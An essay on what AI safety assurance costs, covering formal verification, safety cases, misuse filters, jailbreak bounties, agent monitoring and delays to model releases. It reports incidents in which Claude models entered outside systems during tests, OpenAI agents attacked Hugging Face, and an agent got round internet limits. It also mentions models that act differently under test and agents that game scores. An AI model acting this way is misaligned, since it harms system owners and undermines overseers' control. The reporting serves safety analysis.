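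The tools are also less trustworthy than the checker behind seL4's proof. The competition recorded 94 results from one tool, but only one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. But tools are getting cheaper to build. Two researchers made the second-placed entry, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it settled 98 percent as many problems as the winner.

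### Why language is harder

A small change is easier to define for an image, whose pixels are numbers, than for text, which consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Trying every text is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with no access to a model's internals may, in the worst case, have to try them all. Verification therefore needs a set of texts with structure that mathematics can exploit.

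Researchers have made progress by verifying only part of the system. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives exact guarantees for only the final stage of guardrail classifiers, which screen requests to a language model. Bounds computed through the whole classifier are too loose to be useful because approximation errors build up.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use verifiers to check whether the simplified stand-ins researchers use to interpret a language model match what it computes. They apply the verifiers one layer at a time because the tools can't yet handle a full model. They also found that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, changed its prediction of the next token for 21 percent of sentences when they replaced one word with a synonym. A verifier can't prove robustness that a model doesn't have, so in such cases more computing would only find the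 counterexample sooner. It's also unclear whether the prediction should always stay the same, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

### Guaranteed safe AI

If engineers can't verify a whole model, they may still be able to verify the actions it takes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of methods that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

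An AI system that schedules power stations might have a world model covering demand, weather and the capacity of each power line. The specification might be that the chance of overloading a line in the next hour stays below one in a million. The AI would propose a schedule, and a gatekeeper program would accept it only with a valid proof that the schedule meets the specification. Otherwise a simple backup controller would take over.

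The strongest argument for this design is that its safety doesn't depend on understanding or trusting the AI. A model that behaves well only during tests can pass them, but a sound proof checker will still reject its bad schedules. Because the gatekeeper checks the schedule rather than the network, the network's size hardly affects the cost. Developers can keep the world model and specification when they switch to a larger network, so these are a shared cost, F in the formula for the cost of assurance. An untrusted AI can also search for the proofs, as it can for ordinary software.

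The main objection is that the proof holds only inside the world model. Engineers have good models of power lines, but nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people respond to conversations with a chatbot. Modelling even a narrow area takes a lot of work. According to *Safeguarded AI*, a programme page from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one team interviewed more than 80 professionals while modelling drug supply chains.

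Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of the same programme, calls for models that allow for unknown probabilities, along with monitors that check whether events still match the model. This makes the approach more credible for systems that change slowly enough for a backup to take over in time. But a cautious world model also leads the gatekeeper to reject useful actions, which reduces performance.

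Another objection is that no formula captures all the harm an AI system could do. The reply is to make the specification cover less, and Ammann suggests, for example, limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That is feasible for a named harm such as a blackout. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the thesis treats how to combine the preferences of the people affected as an open problem.

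The third part is the proof. Ammann concedes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size and expects AI to change that, though she adds that the gain depends on how reliable and aligned the AI systems are. Better proof-finding would help less with the world model and specification, because people have to examine both however they were written. I expect the total cost for a power grid to be high but possible to estimate. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody appears to have published an estimate, and it isn't clear what the world model would contain.

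### What ARIA is paying for

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Dalrymple launched the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million award and moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. According to its funding page, the award would have gone to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning part. The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams had joined the original applications work. Those teams will finish their projects, but ARIA dropped the planned second round for physical systems such as energy networks.

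Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons: AI progress was faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The second reason shows a weakness that more money for proofs wouldn't fix. A gatekeeper permits only what someone has modelled, but much of a general assistant's commercial appeal comes from its willingness to attempt almost anything. If one developer adopted gatekeepers and its rivals didn't, it would give up much of its product while they could carry on as before.

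ARIA now wants AI agents to write software and hardware designs with machine-checked proofs, starting with cybersecurity. It has awarded £22 million to eight projects, an average of £2.75 million each, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A continuing call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. These sums are in the same range as seL4's total cost, but they are budgets, and nobody yet knows how much verified software they will buy. The £59 million also can't serve as a price for verifying a frontier model, because the programme no longer aims to show that such models can be deployed safely behind gatekeepers.

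### Safety cases as the cheaper substitute

Frontier developers instead use safety cases, which can combine many kinds of incomplete evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case has to hold only in a given context. This keeps the cost down, since a developer can argue that a model is safe enough for customers who reach it through a monitored service without claiming it is safe in every use.

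The simplest evidence that a model won't give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon is a set of tests in which the model can't provide such help. The testers have to show that they tried hard enough, with good tools and expert prompts, because a weak test also makes a model look harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out this kind of help through testing, and released their models with additional safeguards. The claim then depends on what the safeguards prevent rather than what the model can do, and supporting it takes more evidence.

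| Part of the case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Tests | Skilled testers tried to bring out the dangerous ability, and their tasks resemble the real threat |
| Safeguards | Capable attackers, with enough time and a reason to succeed, failed to get past them |
| Monitoring | Staff planted known bad cases, measured how many the monitor caught, and responded in time |
| The whole argument | Independent readers with enough access looked for gaps and alternative explanations |

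Separate test results for each safeguard don't show how well the safeguards work together. If a filter misses one harmful request in 100 and a monitor misses one in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past both, assuming the monitor does just as well on requests that fooled the filter. If the same disguise works on both, as many as one in 100 could get through. The developer has to test the safeguards together as well as separately to learn how much their failures overlap.

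In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Making the case during training, rather than at deployment, would change the evidence it needs. Partway through a run, testers can examine only the current version of the model and must forecast what further training will add. Even before the model has customers, it could act outside its permitted environment if it uses tools during training, and someone could steal it. The safety case would therefore have to cover the isolation of the training environment, the protection of the model's parameters and the ability of staff to stop the run. Formal verification could help with isolation, since a verified kernel such as seL4 can confine an untrusted program. The developer would have to repeat some of the work as the model improved, and any wait for approval would add to the cost of delay.

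Figures exist for some items, such as the extra computing that certain safeguards use. Nobody appears to have published the cost of a complete safety case for a frontier model, or the cost of showing that its tests were strong enough, its safeguards sufficient and its monitoring reliable. A government therefore has no public cost figure to compare with the benefits of OpenAI's proposal.

### How many tests a small failure rate needs

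Part of the price can be worked out from statistics. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Zero failures in 3,000 trials therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To support a claim of one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials.

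At an invented price of 10 cents per automated trial, three million trials would cost $300,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. If an expert has to judge each answer for $50, the judging costs $150 million. Automatic judging is cheaper but can miss failures. If it detects only half of them, the developer needs six million trials to support the same claim.

The trials also have to be independent and representative, which is harder to achieve. Three million variations on 3,000 questions may provide little more evidence than the 3,000 questions would. Bengio and colleagues also note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a clean test record is weak evidence about deployment if the model behaves differently there. Attackers search for requests that make the model fail and reuse them, so a failure rate of one in a million under ordinary use gives little reassurance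 about deliberate misuse.

Real use provides the most representative trials. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If each had one conversation a week, three million conversations would take place in about 45 minutes, though someone would still have to pay to check them. At a failure rate of one in a million, about 700 conversations a week would go wrong. Developers can learn from these failures when each does little harm. If a failure could kill many people, they need the evidence before release, when representative trials are hardest to get.

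## What safeguards, testing and security cost an AI developer

A developer that can't rule out rare failures before release has to keep paying afterwards to prevent, catch and repair them. Developers mostly report this work in hours, head-counts and percentages rather than prices. Many of the available figures are the company's own measurements from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and another developer's costs could be quite different.

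The main costs grow for different reasons:

| Cost | What the developer buys | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Example conversations, ratings of answers, computing for training | Each new model |
| Pre-release evaluations | Expert testers, test tasks, computing for trials | Each new model and each new danger to test for |
| Misuse filters | Extra computing on every exchange | Customers' use |
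| Monitoring of AI agents | Automatic screening of actions, staff to review what it blocks | The number of actions agents take |
| Protection of model weights | Secure computing clusters, access controls, security engineers | Time, and the number of people and systems with access |
| Incident response | Investigations, repairs, outside reviews | The number and seriousness of incidents |

If customers double their use of an existing model, the cost of running filters doubles, but the cost of safety training stays the same. A company that has few customers but runs thousands of AI agents internally pays little for filters and a lot for monitoring.

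### Safety training and pre-release evaluations

Safety training uses examples and rewards to shape which requests a model refuses and how it behaves when its instructions are incomplete. The cost of this training is hard to separate from the cost of making the model useful, as InstructGPT showed. OpenAI gave its early figures for instruction training in months rather than dollars.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses major new algorithms for safety, and for how easily staff can monitor the resulting model, before using them in training. The assessments take researchers' time, and the company gives up whatever performance each rejected algorithm would have added.

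The cost of pre-release evaluations is easier to estimate, at least for the part where people try to break a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test of Anthropic's first filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the testers worked 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). At an assumed $150 an hour, that range implies a cost of $0.5 million to $1.1 million. Anthropic may well have paid less, because it tied payment to success and nobody fully succeeded.

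This money paid for evidence about one safeguard against one family of dangers, and the version tested was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic then built a more practical version and checked it with automated tests, in which it refused over 95 percent of attempted jailbreaks, while the model alone refused 14 percent. The thousands of hours of human testing therefore don't apply directly to the version whose running costs the company reported. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bounty programme on the first generation of filters did find one universal jailbreak. A developer that substantially changes a safeguard has to pay for much of the testing again.

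### The falling price of misuse filters

A misuse filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads both the user's request and the main model's answer, and stops the exchange if it predicts harm. Anthropic's researchers wrote rules for what the filter should allow and forbid, then had a language model generate training examples from them. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

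Sharma and colleagues found that the first practical version of the filter needed 23.7 percent more computing than the unguarded model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05 percent of real requests, and Anthropic puts its extra computing at about 1 percent. For a developer that spends a hypothetical $1 billion a year on serving customers, the filter's annual cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

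Much of the saving comes from using the expensive filter rarely. If every exchange gets a cheap check and only suspicious ones get a thorough check, the average cost is

K = c₁ + q·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the thorough one, and q is the share of exchanges that need both. In an intermediate design, the cheap check was a language model that cost about a third as much as the thorough one, and it passed on about 10 percent of exchanges. K was then 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times c₂. The final design uses a linear probe instead, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. That makes c₁ almost zero. Since the probe passed on 5.5 percent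 of traffic, K fell to about 0.055 times c₂, an eighth of what it had been.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the final design with two intermediate ones and with their own rebuild of the first generation. They counted a weakness as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Filter system | Computing, relative to the rebuild | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
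|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model filters in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing looks plausible, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent, close to the 1 percent Anthropic reports. However, Anthropic calculated its figure for Claude Opus 4, one of its more expensive models. The same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

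The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes it as an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt first generation. The final design also refuses slightly more requests than the two costlier ones. The original 0.38 percent is uncertain too. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* notes that this increase wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to 19 extra refusals.

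The tests also don't settle whether the final design is harder to break. If it were no stronger than the rebuilt first generation, testers would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-filter design, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. A developer that wants protection against people with that level of skill has to pay for similarly skilled testers.

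An average refusal rate also does not show which users are refused most. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. If 1 percent of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the wrongful refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean that the system refused one in 20 of those requests.

### Monitoring AI agents

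An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, instead of only answering questions. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports the company's account of its main internal research platform in August 2026. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time. Software screened every action before an agent could carry it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

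That is about 370 decisions a second, and more than 21,000 blocked actions in the month. At a hundredth of a cent per check, a billion checks cost $100,000 a month, and at one cent they cost $10 million, so a developer has a strong reason to use cheap checks first here too.

If people have to review what the software blocks, they cost more than the computing. At ten minutes per blocked action, reviewing the August total would take about 3,500 hours, or full-time work for 22 people. If the software were more cautious and blocked one action in 4,700, the reviews would take 220 people. A developer can therefore save a lot of money by making its screening less sensitive, and outsiders who see only the number of blocked actions can't tell whether it has done so.

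A rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful or that the screening missed most of what they tried. To find out which, staff have to plant harmful actions and count how many the software stops. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists other measures Anthropic proposes, including the share of agent activity it monitors and how long a review takes. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have embedded evaluators track such figures. These evaluators are outside examiners with access close to an employee's.

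### Protecting the model's weights

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a theft would waste much of what the developer has spent on both.

Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company now blocks outgoing traffic from its clusters by default and has cut the number of people and programs that can access the weights or customer data. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. Claude helps write the replacements, but Anthropic will have to maintain them for as long as it uses them.

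The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total doesn't show how serious the issues were, what the repairs cost, or how capable an attacker the company could now stop. The attacker's capability matters because keeping out a foreign intelligence service takes far more than keeping out an ordinary criminal.

Staff numbers give a better idea of the cost. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. By the end of November it had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each engineer, the first 150 would cost about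 $75 million a year. Most of this need not be new spending, because these engineers were already on the payroll, but Anthropic loses the product work they would otherwise have done.

AI has made security flaws easier to find, but someone still has to repair them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and had confirmed repairs for 629, or about 12 percent. The company can order its engineers to fix its own systems, but repairs to open-source projects fall to their maintainers. Many of them are volunteers, so a developer's safety work can create unpaid work for other people.

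### Responding to incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A mistake in an outside testing firm's setup gave the models internet access. Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its own. It also built a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

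Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A developer that saves money on training or isolation can thus end up paying for incident response. The incidents will probably also make future evaluations more expensive. ITPro reports that Anthropic's new rules require outside testers to use isolated environments without internet access and to monitor models continuously. The testers have to pay for this and may pass the cost on to developers.

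A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), an unofficial summary of an Anthropic risk report, describes a filter against biological misuse that did not run on conversations with the contractors who gave feedback on the company's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers.

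Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the 133 million conversations it had kept, and staff then read 62 flagged ones. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. Having people spend a minute on each conversation would have taken more than 1,000 person-years. AI made the investigation feasible, but only because the company had stored the conversations.

The yearly cost of incidents can be written as

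expected cost = λ × (I + H)

where λ is the number of incidents a year, I is what the developer spends on each response, and H is the harm to everyone else. I appears in the developer's accounts. H is an externality unless the developer compensates those it harms, such as the organisations whose systems the Claude models entered.

### Does safety always cost performance?

Some safety work makes the product better. At Anthropic, Claude checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Catching those bugs would have made the service more reliable, so a company might pay for these reviews even if it didn't care about preventing catastrophes. However, the estimate is based on bugs that were already known, and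 a full account would also include the time engineers spend on false alarms.

Restricted clusters offer some benefit to business customers, who value the protection of their data as well as the model's weights, but they can slow down the company's researchers. Filters offer most users no direct benefit, though better engineering can sharply reduce their cost. A safety tax measured for one generation of safeguards is therefore a poor guide to the next.

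The size of the tax also depends on what the customer could have used instead. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, an AI newsletter, describes two Anthropic models that differ only in their restrictions. Claude Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry, and gives worse answers about building advanced AI. Claude Mythos 5 doesn't have these restrictions. For a chemist, Fable 5 is much worse than Mythos 5, while a programmer who writes accounting software may see no difference. But if Anthropic would not have offered Mythos 5 to the general public, the programmer's alternative to Fable 5 was an older model, and the restrictions made a better one available.

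### Can AI do the safety research?

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents, working largely on their own, researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The experiment had a clear measure of success. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

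(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would score 50 percent. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97 percent in 800 agent-hours. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. There were nine agents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If they split the hours evenly and worked at the same time, they needed less than four days.

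The two researchers would have worked about 80 hours between them in a normal week. At an assumed $250 an hour, their time would cost $20,000, about the same as the $18,000 spent on the agents' computing. The agents did much better for similar money, but they had ten times as many hours, and the result doesn't show how far the researchers would have got with 800. The $18,000 also excludes the time of the people who chose the problem and designed the scoring.

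Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where it would need to work. The task also suited AI unusually well. The agents could try many ideas and measure each against a known ceiling, which existed only because the researchers already had the correct answers. People supervising a system more capable than themselves may not have those answers. Many other safety questions, such as whether a model would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching, have no agreed score. An agent optimizing an imperfect score may find a method that scores well without solving the problem. Most safety research has nothing like a proof checker, so people have to judge the results.

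Even very cheap research would reduce only part of the total. If research and shared tools make up a share s of the cost of assurance, and AI makes them k times cheaper, the new total is

1 − s + s/k

of the old one. With s at 30 percent and k at 10, the total falls by 27 percent. If the research became free, it would fall by 30 percent, because the developer would still have to pay for filters, monitoring and security. Checking the AI's work can also become the slowest step. The Next Web reports that this has already happened with programming at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

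## What it costs to delay or withhold a model

Safety work takes time as well as money. The cost of delay, D in the first section's formula, includes lost revenue and lost ground to rivals. It also includes slower research, because the developer's own researchers have to keep using an older and perhaps less helpful model.

What a developer loses, and when, depends on what it holds back. If it withholds a finished model, it loses revenue immediately, although its staff can still use the model. If it postpones pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, customers may notice nothing for months. If it only keeps a new model from its own capability researchers, it loses research but can still sell the model.

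### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of the company. Anthropic kept selling other models in the meantime, including Opus 4.7. An unauthorised group still got access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April.

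NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, after Claude models entered outside computer systems during security tests.

OpenAI's first pause came after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Both measures applied to training, so customers could keep using the existing models. On 3 September, OpenAI began offering a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected organisations.

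The second pause was wider, and followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access. Within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market by then. A few weeks later the AI commentator thezvi was waiting for version 6.2.

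On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Current models stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

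Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, though it had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. It will experiment with a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. They can use it for security, alignment and safety research once the company has cleared it for internal use, Mathur reports.

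### How new models drive revenue

In the public share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic acknowledges that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue, according to The Indian Express (2026). About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid based on how much they used Claude. These customers can spend more as soon as a better model appears, and many can cut back just as quickly.

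Anthropic's quarterly revenue doesn't show how much a single model adds. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and, according to thezvi, $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second. Those figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, when Anthropic withheld Mythos most of the time, and grew more slowly in the third, after the model's release. Growth might have been even faster with an earlier release, but nobody can observe that.

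In thezvi's view, the third quarter was slower because of customers' dislike of several Opus models, problems with how Fable retains data, and strong competition from Astra. Others attribute the slowdown to the season. Any estimate of what the postponed model would have earned is therefore an assumption.

### Six weeks in dollars

Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a share g. With quarterly revenue Q and a delay of w weeks, the revenue it goes without is

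(Q / 13) × g × w

At $16.8 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in about $1.29 billion a week. A model that increased revenue by 10 percent would add about $0.13 billion a week, so a six-week delay would defer about $0.8 billion. This is an illustration, and the estimate depends on the assumed 10 percent.

| Assumed rise in revenue | Extra revenue per week | Revenue deferred by six weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
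| 2% | $26 million | $0.16 billion |
| 5% | $65 million | $0.39 billion |
| 10% | $129 million | $0.78 billion |
| 20% | $258 million | $1.55 billion |
| 50% | $646 million | $3.88 billion |

The table is also based on revenue staying at its third-quarter level. A model that starts pre-training in January will reach customers months later, when the company may be much larger. If revenue grew by 45 percent in each of two more quarters, the figure in the 10 percent row would rise to about $1.6 billion.

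A delay can postpone revenue without reducing it. Suppose a model would earn Anthropic $3.4 billion over 26 weeks before a successor replaced it, but its release slips by six weeks. If the successor is also six weeks late, Anthropic still earns the $3.4 billion, only later. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, that wait costs about $39 million. If the successor arrives on its original date, the model sells for only 20 weeks and Anthropic loses about $0.8 billion. Customers who pay by use won't buy extra later to make up for the weeks they missed. A rival can also shorten the selling period by releasing a better model.

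Profit could also fall by less than revenue. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year. If it could cut those costs in proportion to lost sales, losing $0.8 billion of sales would reduce profit by about $0.35 billion. But it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments that are largely due however much capacity it uses. Unless it found another use for the idle machines, profit would fall by closer to $0.8 billion.

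The same delay used to cost far less. In May 2025 Claude was bringing in just over $2 billion a year, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, and a six-week wait for a 10 percent improvement would have deferred about $23 million. Anthropic argued at the time that its policy of not releasing certain models without adequate safeguards gave it a commercial reason to finish the safeguards early. The same wait would now defer more than thirty times as much revenue, which gives the company more reason to finish safeguards early but also more reason to relax the policy.

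### Do rivals gain?

Losing customers could easily cost more than six weeks of deferred sales. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 21 percent of its third-quarter revenue, an average of $0.7 billion each. If one of them left for a quarter, the company would lose nearly as much as in the 10 percent illustration.

How likely a delay is to put a company behind its rivals depends on the company's lead. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would nearly halve a three-month lead and would put a company that was one month ahead behind. Only the difference between a company's delay and its rivals' delays changes its lead. If Anthropic and OpenAI both lose six weeks in the same period, their positions relative to each other don't change, but both lose ground to any company that carried on.

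There is little direct evidence that rivals have gained from these pauses. Anthropic's weaker third quarter suggests that customers respond when a competitor has a better model, but Anthropic was releasing models throughout that quarter. Postponing the other model can't have lost Anthropic customers in December either, since that model would still have been in training. Only the hold on general release could have had such a quick effect.

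A one-day rise in use of a rival's model, such as Google's Gemini 4 Neon, would be weak evidence that customers left because of the delay. People try new models when they come out, and customers who pay by use can test one without giving up Claude. Better evidence would come from tracking the same customers' spending for several weeks before and after the announcement and comparing it with what happens after ordinary releases.

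The share price has the same problem. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. For a company worth about $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $200 billion, some 250 times the $0.8 billion in the illustration. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but that is too strong, because the forced buying could have hidden a negative reaction.

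### The lost research

Research losses are harder to price because a better model also helps build the next one. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's main business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that around 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace doubled, AI added 80 percent of the original pace, or 20 percent for each of four successive models if they contributed equally.

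A developer that goes without such a model for w days loses 0.2 × w days of research at the original pace. The 14-day wait loses 2.8 days, and a six-week delay loses 8.4 days minus whatever the continuing small-scale research recovers. These figures are rough, since METR's range is wide and much AI research is not well specified. The loss recurs with every new model, so a company that trains four a year under the 14-day rule loses about 11 days of research annually.

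### Sacrifice or publicity

Anthropic arguably made a real sacrifice by withholding Mythos for four months. That is a long time when rivals are only months behind, and Anthropic did it before it had a share price to support. The company has also moved senior technical staff from capability work to safety. Tech Trenches is sceptical but believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

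The evidence that publicity was a motive is mostly about timing. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and it released the new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. The second essay came eleven days after that. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) notes that the second essay also appeared amid growing criticism from the AI safety community. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested instead that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway, in which case the delay would cost it very little.

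There may also be a regulatory motive. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to test its models, use outside evaluators and wait longer before release. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford this far more easily than a newcomer can. Taking such steps voluntarily also makes it easier to argue that the rules are workable. But a company can want that advantage and still believe the danger is real, and the delay costs it the same amount whatever its motive.

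Outsiders can't verify the delay because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Embedded evaluators could check the training schedule from before the decision and records of how the company used its computers in November and December. If the computers set aside for pre-training went to other capability work, the company gave up less than six weeks of capability work. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. That makes outright deception risky but wouldn't reveal a delay that was merely convenient.

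The prospectus suggests that Anthropic would be less willing to act alone, warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators alone but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the postponed pre-training as a step towards slowing frontier AI development and introduced the 14-day wait, without making either conditional on rivals doing the same.

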